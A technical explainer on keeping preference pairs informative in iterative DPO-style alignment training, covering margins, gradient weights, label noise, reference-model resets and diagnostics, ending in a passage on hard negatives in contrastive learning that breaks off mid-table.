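# Keeping preference pairs informative as a language model improves over repeated rounds of alignment training

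## How repeated preference training works and what one pair teaches

Preference training teaches a language model through comparisons. Given two responses to the same prompt, it raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Comparisons help most where people can recognise quality but cannot easily write it down as a rule. For example, a reader can pick between two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish without an answer key (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

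The simplest form of preference training goes through a fixed collection of comparisons once. Many developers now use iterative alignment, in which they train the model, have the improved model write new responses, compare those, and train again. Because the comparisons come from the model's own responses, they change as the model changes. A model that has become good at a prompt may answer it eight times in much the same way, and a person or an automated judge then has to pick the best of eight responses that barely differ. Whether the resulting comparison is still worth training on depends on how a single comparison changes the model, which a short piece of mathematics describes exactly.

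### One round

Each round starts with a set of prompts and the current policy, which is the language model in training. The policy writes several responses to each prompt. These responses are called on-policy because they come from the current policy, not from another model or an older version. A labeller then decides which responses are better. The labeller may be a person, a reward model (which scores each response), a second language model acting as judge, or an automatic check such as a comparison with a known answer. The developer forms preference pairs from the labelled responses, each with a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and trains the policy on them. The updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

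The usual way to form a pair is best-and-worst pairing. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) samples eight responses per prompt and takes the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, did the same for open-ended requests, with a reward model as labeller. For mathematics, they used an automatic checker and paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. They skipped problems whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, because these gave no pair. In a run that mixed the two kinds of task, this excluded about half of the mathematics problems in each batch.

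The same experiments show why the loop is worth repeating. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially solved 47.4% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Training on responses sampled once at the outset raised the score to 53.7%, while sampling fresh responses every 100 training steps raised it to 58.9%, and sampling them at every step raised it to 58.7%. On open-ended requests the gap was wider, with a win rate of 53.2% for responses sampled once and 83.1% for fresh ones at every step. Most of the benefit therefore comes from refreshing the responses at all, and rather little from doing so at every step. In practice, rounds differ enormously in length. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Nie, Guan and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of a social-chat model at Meta, where one round included collecting user conversations, building new reward models, running several kinds of training and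 usually releasing the model publicly.

### From comparisons to a loss

To train on a comparison, one needs a rule that connects "this response won" to a number. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

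The logistic, or sigmoid, function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability.

A reward model is an attempt to learn these hidden scores. In the common design, as Lambert describes it, a developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs one number per response, and adjusts the whole until the observed winners become as probable as possible under the formula above. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses that score as a reward. The policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, has to maximise

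$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy we use to measure how far the policy has changed. It is usually the model as it was before this training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

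Their own contribution, direct preference optimization or DPO, removes the reinforcement learning step. The objective above has a known best solution, in which the policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

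The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself. To keep it short, write $s(y)$ for the shift in a response's log probability from the reference model to the policy:

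$$s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big)\Big].$$

In this formula, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The shift is positive if a response is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. The loss falls when the policy raises the chosen response's shift by more than the rejected one's.

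DPO is no longer the strongest method. Lambert puts it slightly behind methods based on reinforcement learning, and Nie and colleagues now use it mainly for urgent fixes to safety and style, relying on reinforcement learning for most of the training. DPO remains in wide use because it is simple and needs little compute. It is also the method in which the effect of a single pair is easiest to see.

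### Two margins

Two different quantities go by the name of margin, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble. The explicit margin is the labeller's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The implicit margin is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss:

$$m = \beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,].$$

The explicit margin is a judgement about two texts, while the implicit margin measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on those texts. *Less is More* (2025) compared the two margins across a preference dataset and found them only weakly correlated.

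Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and the log probability of the chosen response rises by 5, from −120 under the reference model to −115 under the policy, while that of the rejected response falls by 15, from −118 to −133. The two changes differ by 20, so the implicit margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the log probability of the chosen response had instead fallen by 10 and that of the rejected response by 30, the implicit margin would still be 2, even though the policy would have become less likely to write the chosen response. This drop is called likelihood displacement, and Lambert notes that it is common in DPO. It can't be detected from the margin alone.

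Papers define margins differently, so their published figures are not always directly comparable. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) leaves $\beta$ out of the implicit margin, which would turn the example's 2 into a 20. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, take absolute values of both margins, which hides disagreement between the policy and the labeller. Here both margins keep their signs, and the implicit margin includes $\beta$.

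The DPO loss contains the implicit margin but not the explicit one. If a reward model scores the two responses in one pair 9 and 2, and those in another pair 5.01 and 5.00, both pairs enter the loss in the same form. The labeller's confidence affects training only if the developer uses it to select or weight the pairs.

### The weight and the direction

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. For one pair, the DPO update is proportional to

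$$\beta \cdot \underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}} \cdot \underbrace{(g_c - g_r)}_{\text{direction}}, \qquad g_c = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x), \qquad g_r = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x).$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the gradient with respect to the parameters, which is the parameter change that most rapidly increases the quantity written after the symbol. The direction therefore combines a push towards the chosen response with a push away from the rejected one. The weight is a number between 0 and 1 that scales this combined push.

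The weight depends on nothing but the implicit margin, and it drops quickly:

| Implicit margin | Weight | Compared with a pair at margin 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | the same |
| 2 | 0.12 | about a quarter |
| 5 | 0.007 | about one seventy-fifth |

The weight rises towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative. This is designed to focus training on pairs that the policy orders differently from the label, with little weight on pairs it already orders as labelled. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

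### Four ways a pair fails to teach

Suppose one could measure the true quality of the policy's responses, and call $u$ the direction in parameter space that improves it fastest. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, use such a direction in a simplified, linear model of DPO. Write $d$ for the direction of the pair's update. Then for a small training step of size $\eta$, the improvement due to one pair is approximately

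$$\eta\,\beta \cdot \sigma(-m) \cdot \|u\|\,\|d\| \cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between $u$ and $d$. Nobody knows $u$ in practice, but the product is useful anyway, because it leaves only a few ways for a pair to be worthless. The weight can be close to zero. The direction can be short. The cosine can be negative, so that the pair makes the policy worse, or it can be close to zero, so that the pair moves the policy a long way to no purpose.

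A weight close to zero means that the policy has already learned the pair. This is the least harmful failure, since the pair mostly just wastes computation. However, Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so a batch of tiny gradients may not produce tiny steps. Lanchantin and colleagues saw DPO runs diverge suddenly and suspected this mechanism. They made the runs more stable by raising the constant in Adam that limits the rescaling.

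A short direction means that the two responses are alike. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word pieces in which a model writes), so if two responses begin with the same 200 tokens, those tokens contribute identical gradients, which cancel exactly, and only the tokens from the first difference onward count. Cai and colleagues give the example of a programming task whose correct answer is `max(xs)`, the largest number in a list. The wrong answer `min(xs)` gets the most important part wrong, the choice of the maximum. The wrong answer `max(0, max(xs))` gets that part right and only adds a mistaken lower limit of zero, so pairing it with the correct answer doesn't teach the policy to choose the maximum. That pair is still the right one for a policy whose only remaining mistake is the lower limit.

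Two responses can be equally good but worded very differently, like two essays that follow different plans. Each such pair pushes the policy hard, but the label is essentially random, so over many pairs the pushes cancel. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a version of this for chosen and rejected responses drawn independently. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then the reference model, reweighted according to the ratio of each response's frequency among the chosen to its frequency among the rejected. If the two groups have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the best policy is the reference model itself. Near-ties with varied wording therefore add noise and teach nothing overall, which arguably makes them worse than pairs of near-identical texts.

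The same problem occurs outside DPO. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, compares each response's score with the average for its group. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that when every response in a group has the same score, there is again nothing to learn from.

A negative cosine typically means that the label is wrong. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses both the direction $d$ and the sign of the implicit margin. Because the sign changes, wrong labels do harm out of proportion to their number. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's own margin for that pair was −5.5, meaning that the policy favoured the correct answer. The DPO loss gives a margin of −5.5 a weight of 0.996, so the pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction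 at nearly full strength because the policy favoured the correct answer. A correctly labelled pair with a margin of +5.5 would have a weight of 0.004.

Wrong labels also cancel part of the update from correct ones. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random and all pairs carry the same weight, the average update is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. It falls to 80% of its size when one label in ten is wrong and to zero when half are wrong. The error rate could rise toward one half as a policy's responses become more alike, since *AIPO* (2024) observes that a reward model has trouble ranking similar responses accurately.

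The cosine is close to zero when the responses differ in ways unrelated to what the training is meant to improve. A label applies to a whole response, and the direction $d$ includes every difference between the two responses, including their facts, argument, length, headings and emojis. The loss doesn't distinguish the differences that led to the label from the rest. Over a large dataset, the effects of a feature that varies independently of the label tend to cancel out, but those of a feature correlated with the label add up, and the policy learns that feature even if it is unintended. It is rarely possible to tell from a single pair that it rewards a shortcut, so one has to compare the chosen responses as a group with the rejected ones.

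This can happen even when every label is correct. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, an automatic checker judged correctness, but early in training the model's shorter answers were more often right than its longer ones. Chosen responses were therefore shorter on average, and in runs that became unstable the policy eventually wrote extremely short answers and performed worse. When a reward model supplied the labels, responses instead drifted longer, which they attributed to the reward model's known bias towards length. Nie and colleagues try to keep the problem out of their reward model by filtering pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, and by tracking how stylistic features compare between chosen and rejected responses.

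### What happens when the reference model is reset

In repeated training, the developer must choose a reference model for each round. A common choice is to reset it to the current policy. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, describe this as the standard form of iterative DPO, and *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) also uses the model that the policy starts from in each cycle as the reference.

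Because of the reset, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the same model at the first step of the round, so both shifts in the implicit margin, $s(y_c)$ and $s(y_r)$, equal 0. Hence $m = 0$ for every pair, and every weight is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) also notes that the implicit reward of the starting policy is zero by definition. The first update is then $\beta/2$ times the average direction over the pairs in the batch.

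If the signal is already weak when such a round begins, small weights therefore cannot be the cause. The problem must lie in the directions, because the responses are too similar, labels are wrong, or the responses differ in ways that don't matter. The loss at the start of a round is $\log 2$, about 0.693, for both excellent and random pairs, so it gives no information about the data.

The policy keeps what it learned before the reset, but the margin no longer reflects it. The learning shows up in the new responses instead. Suppose that in the first round the policy often confused miles with kilometres, and that training fixed this. In the second round, all eight responses to a question about distances convert the units correctly, so no new pair contrasts a right conversion with a wrong one. If the developer puts the old pair back into the second round, the reset raises its weight from a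 small value to 0.5 again, and training repeats a lesson the policy has already learned.

If the reference model instead stays fixed across rounds, the implicit margin accumulates everything the policy has learned since the first round began, and new pairs can start a round with small weights. Lanchantin and colleagues used both arrangements, updating the reference in their repeated mathematics runs and holding it fixed for open-ended requests. Readers of a training log therefore need to know which arrangement produced its margins and weights. Updating the reference has a drawback too, since Fu and Xue argue that it carries the effects of one round's wrong labels into the next round's reference model.

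Even after a reset, the weights are equal only for the first step. Pairs the policy learns easily then gain margin and lose weight, while pairs it fails to learn keep a weight of 0.5 or more and make up a growing share of the total update. Some of these are correctly labelled but hard, and they are the most valuable pairs in the batch. The policy fails to learn others because their labels are wrong. Both kinds get the same weight, so telling them apart takes information from outside the loss.

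## Checking whether the gap between responses is shrinking

When repeated preference training slows down, a natural suspicion is that the chosen and rejected responses have become too alike. This is awkward to check, because people use the word "margin" for several different things. In the same run, some of them can shrink while others hold steady or grow. At least four are worth keeping apart:

- the strength of a human annotator's preference, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better";
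- the score gap, which is the explicit margin as measured by an outside judge that stays the same from round to round;
- the implicit margin, which DPO builds up while it trains on a pair;
- the similarity of the two responses' internal representations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes when it reads them. Here a narrowing gap shows up as a rise.

### What annotators notice

Meta made an early, large measurement of this gap while developing its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses, picked one, and rated their preference as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. As newer models supplied the responses, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" ratings rose sharply and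 the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Meta attributed this shift to annotators increasingly having to choose between two equally good responses.

This happened even though Meta took the two responses from different model variants and varied the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to keep them diverse. But as the models changed, Meta also brought in more annotators and asked for harder prompts, and the average response grew from about 160 tokens to about 259. Any of these changes could have shifted the ratings. Ratings would be easier to compare across rounds if every round used the same prompts and, as far as possible, the same annotators. Mixing in some old pairs would also show whether the annotators' standards have drifted.

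Weaker preferences matter because they are harder to reproduce. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, but on only 54.7% of the "negligibly better or unsure" ones. If the annotators were right and this reward model supplied the training labels, the $1 - 2\varepsilon$ rule for randomly flipped labels implies that the average update would keep about 61% of its size on the clearest pairs and about 9% on the near-ties. The true figure for near-ties is uncertain because annotators also agree less with each other on those pairs.

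### What a fixed judge measures

Human ratings are expensive, so most developers who track the gap use a judge model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* for self-rewarding training, in which a model labels its own responses. Llama 3.1-8B wrote seven responses to each prompt and scored them on a five-point scale, and the best and worst formed a pair. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the pairs from every round with the same instructions. The gap it measured shrank about ninefold over four rounds.

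This figure is useful because an outside judge measured the gap. If the policy had measured its own gap, a change in how it scored responses would have looked like a change in the responses themselves. The prompts for each round also came from the same pool, which avoids the drift in Meta's data.

However, the policy kept improving. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 model. The policy's win rate on it started at 5.96% and rose to 10.99%, 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69% over the four rounds. Corrected for response length, it rose from 8.73% to 19.92%. The last two rounds added less than the first two, so the signal may well have weakened, but it had not disappeared. The larger Llama 3.1-70B improved in every round on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, with its score rising from 13.0 to 38.9.

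The measured gap can also shrink faster than the real difference between responses, for two reasons. First, a judge that gives both responses 4 or 5 out of 5 has little room to separate them, even if a careful reader could. Second, the policy picked the pairs that GPT-4o-mini scored. If the policy became less able to tell its best response from its worst, the gap would shrink even if the seven responses were as varied as before.

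There is some evidence that the labeller mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced the policy's own scores with those of AutoJ-13B, a separate judge model, ordinary self-rewarding training ended with a win rate of 28.94% instead of 19.69% and an Arena-Hard score of 13.8 instead of 8.8. The length-corrected win rate was no higher at the end, so part of the gain came from longer responses. Even so, the policy's responses seem to have contained usable differences that its own scoring missed.

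The gap between the selected responses can shrink because the sampled responses have become more similar in quality or because the labeller's choices have changed. A developer can separate these causes by having a fixed judge score all the sampled responses, not just the selected pair. The spread across all samples depends on the policy and the prompts, while the gap within the selected pair also depends on the labeller. The judge's version and instructions have to stay the same across rounds, and its scale should go high enough that improved responses don't all get the top score.

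A related measurement suggests that the spread in reward scores narrows as models get stronger. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that keeps drawing responses until another is unlikely to justify the extra compute. Other things equal, it stops sooner when the reward model's scores vary little. On AlpacaEval prompts with a limit of 32 samples, it drew an average of 14.5 for Llama-3.2-3B, 7.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0 for the much stronger Grok-3-Mini. These are different models, not successive rounds of one, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a developer who already uses such a sampler can, with little extra effort, track the average number of samples per prompt as an indicator of the spread, provided the sampler's penalty per sample is held fixed.

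A smaller score gap is not always a problem. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that clearer instructions raise the quality of the worst samples, and that the closer contrast keeps pairs informative, because a pair with a large quality gap soon gets a large implicit margin and hence a weight near zero. Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a shrinking gap because they look at the direction of the update rather than its weight. Both effects are real, but they operate at different times. With a reset reference model, all weights start at 0.5, so the advantage of a close pair can only appear later in the round. That advantage also depends on a small quality gap producing a small implicit margin, and the two are only weakly correlated.

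### Whether similar responses make the gradient vanish

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why converging responses should stop training altogether. They represent each response by a vector $h$, and measure similarity as the cosine between the two vectors, taken from the model's last layer. This similarity rose over the rounds as the score gap shrank. Their theorem then limits the length of the update direction, $g_c - g_r$, by the distance between the vectors:

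$$\|g_c - g_r\| \;\le\; C \,\|h_c - h_r\|.$$

The proof applies the mean value theorem. Between $h_r$ and $h_c$, the gradient cannot change by more than the distance between them times $C$, its fastest rate of change along the straight line joining them. If the vectors converge, this bound goes to zero, and so does the direction term. Since the weight is never more than 1, the whole DPO gradient vanishes.

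The conclusion is certainly right when the two responses are identical. Extending it to similar responses requires several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

First, the proof assumes that responses and vectors correspond one to one, and that the policy is a smooth probability density over vectors. Responses are discrete sequences of tokens, so there is no such density. The proof also requires the factor that converts text probabilities into vector densities to drop out of the gradient. It would not, because the vectors are computed with the parameters $\theta$ that training changes, so the factor would depend on $\theta$ too.

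The theorem shows that $C$ is finite for any given pair, but it does not give one value of $C$ that holds for every pair and every round. If the distance halved while $C$ doubled, the upper bound on the gradient would not change. Even if the bound fell, the actual gradient could be far below it and hardly change.

A more basic objection is that one vector per response mostly summarises what the response is about, whereas the gradient adds up contributions from every token. Two paraphrases that share few tokens can therefore produce a large gradient, as near-ties with varied wording do. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' argument that paraphrases have nearly the same gradient because they have nearly the same vector.

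Finally, does the similarity get close enough to 1? For two vectors of length 1, the distance is

$$\|h_c - h_r\| = \sqrt{2\,(1 - \cos)}.$$

The distance is 0.84 at a cosine of 0.65 and 0.45 at a cosine of 0.90. For it to shrink ninefold from 0.84, as the score gap did, the cosine would have to reach about 0.996. If the vectors differ in length, some distance remains even at a cosine of 1. Wang and colleagues show that the similarity rises, which is much weaker than showing that it converges to 1. The win rate also climbed 2.6 percentage points in the last round, which could not have happened if the gradient had vanished. The bound is best taken as an explanation of why a model learns little from near-copies, not as evidence that this run was about to collapse.

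The similarity between chosen and rejected responses is still worth logging if it has a baseline. Two responses to one prompt will be similar simply because they share a topic, so a useful baseline is the similarity between random pairs of responses to the same prompt. The same frozen model needs to compute all the embeddings in every round. If the policy computes them, the similarity scores can change because training changed the embeddings, even when the responses are the same.

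A more direct test follows from the DPO update. At the first step after a reset, all weights are equal, so the length of a pair's gradient reflects only the length of its direction. Computing this for a few hundred pairs shows whether directions are getting shorter. The ratio of the average gradient's length to the average length of the individual gradients shows whether the pairs agree. For $B$ unrelated directions of equal length, this ratio is about $1/\sqrt{B}$, or 0.18 for a batch of 32. A ratio near that value means that the gradients mostly cancel. A higher ratio means that the model is learning something the pairs have in common, although that could be a shortcut such as response length.

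### Why the implicit margin is a poor alarm

The implicit margin is the easiest of the four to log, since common DPO software reports it at every step, but it is probably the least useful for detecting a fading signal. Resetting the reference model puts the margin near zero at the start of a round even for excellent pairs, yet Wang and colleagues cite a near-zero margin at that point as part of their case for signal decay.

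The margin nearly always grows during a round, because the loss rewards a larger margin. *DRIFT* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B for two rounds, and in each round the implicit reward rose for chosen responses and fell for rejected ones, so the margin widened each time. This confirms that the optimiser was fitting the labels, but the margin would grow in a similar way if many of the labels were wrong.

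Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, provide the clearest case of a widening margin alongside shrinking gains. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, pairing solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. They added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Accuracy on the test problems went from 55.6% to 73.1, 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6% over four rounds. By now these are modest scores, but the pattern is instructive:

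| Round | Accuracy | Gain in points | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 17.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 4.9 | 18% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 3.1 | 14% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 0.5 | 3% |

The last column shows that each round removed a smaller fraction of the remaining errors, so having fewer errors left to fix does not fully explain the slowdown. Pang and colleagues attribute the limit partly to reusing the same problems in every round.

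They also plotted the log probabilities of chosen and rejected solutions during training, and the gap between the two kept widening. This gap differs from the implicit margin only by a scale factor and a constant:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} \;=\; \frac{m}{\beta} \;+\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

The last term stays fixed within a round, so the two quantities rise and fall together. The gap widened in every version of the experiment, including ordinary DPO without the extra term. On the same first-round pairs, ordinary DPO reached 61.8%, against 73.1% with the term. A widening margin therefore did not distinguish a good run from a mediocre one, let alone show whether a round helped much.

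The probability of the chosen solutions did differ, falling under ordinary DPO and rising with the extra term. This suggests that it is better to log the shifts $s(y_c)$ and $s(y_r)$ separately. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from 16 DPO configurations for customer-service agents. Whether the chosen response had gained probability relative to the reference model was a better guide to which checkpoint to keep than either the margin or the share of pairs ranked as labelled.

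Because of the constant in the equation, the implicit margin can be positive even when the policy still favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log probability 20 higher than the chosen one, and training closes 10 of that gap. With $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit margin is +1, but the policy still favours the rejected response by 10. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed this in self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which always treats a human-written response as chosen and the policy's own as rejected. The human-written responses had the higher implicit reward, yet over the rounds they became less probable than the policy's own.

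SPIN aims to close the gap, because a smaller gap means the policy's responses have come to resemble the human ones. Two papers from 2026 nevertheless treat a closing gap as a source of instability. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* argues that once the gap is gone, the loss becomes constant and any policy is optimal. This is strictly true only if the two responses are identical. If they are different responses from the same distribution, the loss still has a single minimum at the reference model, as it does for near-ties.

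*IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the remaining gap at the start of each round and adjusting the loss accordingly. The measure is the average implicit reward of the human responses minus that of the policy's responses. It is informative only if the reward compares the current policy with an earlier model, not with itself. The same method works for ordinary preference pairs. Before training on a new batch, one can compute its implicit margins, using the model from before the first round as the reference. Large positive margins suggest that the new pairs repeat a preference the policy has already learned.

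### Counting the pairs that remain

Some developers track how many usable pairs each round produces. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard self-rewarding baseline in which this number barely changed. Each round used 4,000 prompts with four responses to each, and a prompt produced no pair if the policy gave all four responses the same score out of five. Mistral-7B produced 3,696, 3,588 and 3,646 pairs in three rounds, and the instruction-tuned version produced 3,075, 2,957 and 3,168.

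By these measures the signal looks healthy, but length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval barely improved. Mistral-7B's was 10.65% before training and 10.74% after three rounds. The instruction-tuned version's rose from 23.52% to 24.01%, while its uncorrected rate climbed from 16.14% to 28.44% and its responses nearly doubled in length. The policy was apparently learning mainly to write longer responses.

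Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels. They compared the preference the policy expressed as a judge with the one implied by its own probabilities, given by the sign of the implicit margin. On new pairs, the two disagreed 49.5, 50.3 and 52.5% of the time in successive rounds, close to the 50% expected by chance. At least one of the two signals must have carried almost no information about these pairs. On a standard test of reward models, Mistral-7B's verdicts as a judge were right only about half the time, which suggests that the judge was a large part of the problem.

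A noisy judge can keep the number of usable pairs high indefinitely, even though its labels are poor. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are equally good, and the judge scores each one 3 or 4 with equal probability. The chance that all four get the same score is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. The other seven-eighths of prompts give a pair, so 4,000 prompts would yield about 3,500 pairs with no real difference in quality.

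An automatic checker is better in this respect, since a pair then requires one right and one wrong answer. But the way pairs are built can still keep their number steady. Pang and colleagues drew 30 solutions per problem and formed ten pairs from them, reusing solutions when there were too few right or wrong ones. A problem with only one wrong solution therefore gave as many pairs as a problem with fifteen, but all ten contained the same wrong solution. They also capped the total at about 60,000 pairs and, for the last two rounds, raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to get enough wrong solutions. Their 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round are therefore a poor measure of how often the policy still made mistakes. The number of distinct rejected responses and the share of problems with no wrong solution, both at a fixed temperature, would have been better measures.

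### Why the measurements can disagree

A fall in the outside judge's gap, a widening implicit margin and a level count of pairs are all compatible, and a simple model of a noisy labeller shows how. Let the true quality of the responses to a prompt vary with standard deviation $\tau$, and let the labeller add independent errors with standard deviation $\nu$. If both are normally distributed, best-and-worst pairing gives

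$$\text{labeller's gap} = k\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}, \qquad \text{true gap} = k\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\nu^2}},$$

where $k$ depends only on the number of samples and is about 2.7 for seven. The labeller's gap includes its own errors, because best-and-worst pairing seeks out the responses it has most overrated and most underrated. An outside judge whose errors are unrelated to the labeller's will on average see only the true gap.

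When $\tau = \nu = 1$, the gap in the labeller's scores is 3.8 points and the true gap is 1.9. If the policy becomes more consistent, so that $\tau$ drops to a third while the labeller stays the same, the labeller's gap falls only to 2.9. That drop of a quarter is easy to overlook, and almost every prompt still gives a pair. But the true gap falls nearly sevenfold, to 0.29. A threefold narrowing in the spread of response quality is thus enough to produce close to the ninefold shrinkage that Wang and colleagues measured. DPO can still widen the implicit margin on the resulting pairs, since it needs only two different texts and a label.

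So the most informative single comparison is probably between the labeller's gap and an independent judge's gap on the same pairs. In the example their ratio goes from 2 to 10. When a second judge is too expensive, the labeller can score the selected pair again with fresh randomness. This exposes its random errors, though not a consistent bias such as a taste for length. Other combinations point to other causes:

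| What the log shows | What to suspect | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's gap steady, outside judge's gap falling | The labeller is increasingly picking out its own errors | How often a second scoring reverses the label |
| Both gaps falling, benchmark results still rising | The policy has become consistently good on these prompts | Whether the gap is still wide on harder prompts |
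| Both gaps steady, benchmark results flat | The pairs differ in something the benchmark does not reward, or both judges share a bias | Length and format of chosen against rejected responses |
| Implicit margin rising, chosen responses losing probability | Likelihood displacement | Scores of fresh samples from the trained policy |
| Number of pairs steady, fewer distinct rejected responses | The same few mistakes are filling the dataset | Share of prompts on which every sample is correct |

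These comparisons need a fixed set of prompts kept out of training, with the same number of samples and the same temperature in every round. The set need not be large. If the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.07 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 1 point to 0.5, but not one from 0.15 to 0.1, so the later stages of a ninefold decline would be hard to follow.

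## What contrastive learning found about hard, semi-hard and false negatives

As in preference training, most comparisons in contrastive learning stop being informative once the model improves. This older method trains a model to place similar things close together and different things far apart, and its best-known uses are face recognition and text search. The usual remedy is hard-negative mining, or searching for wrong examples that the model still confuses with right ones. Mining works, but it also turns up a disproportionate number of mislabelled examples, and much of the later research tries to separate these from the truly wrong examples.

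### The triplet loss

A contrastive model turns each item into a vector, called its embedding, and compares two items by the distance between their embeddings. In the face recognition system that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) describe in *FaceNet*, every photograph becomes a vector of length 1. Training uses triplets: an anchor photograph, a positive that shows the same person, and a negative that shows someone else. The triplet loss is

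$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \delta\big),$$

where $d$ is the squared distance, $a$, $p$ and $n$ are the anchor, positive and negative, and $\delta$ is the required margin, or how much farther away the negative has to be than the positive. FaceNet used 0.2. Unlike the explicit and implicit margins, this one is a constant that the developer sets in advance.

Suppose the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor:

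| Squared distance to the negative | Loss | Kind of negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3 | Hard: closer than the positive |
| 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1 | Semi-hard: farther than the positive, but by less than the margin |
| 0.9 | 0, since 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.2 is negative | Easy: farther by more than the margin |

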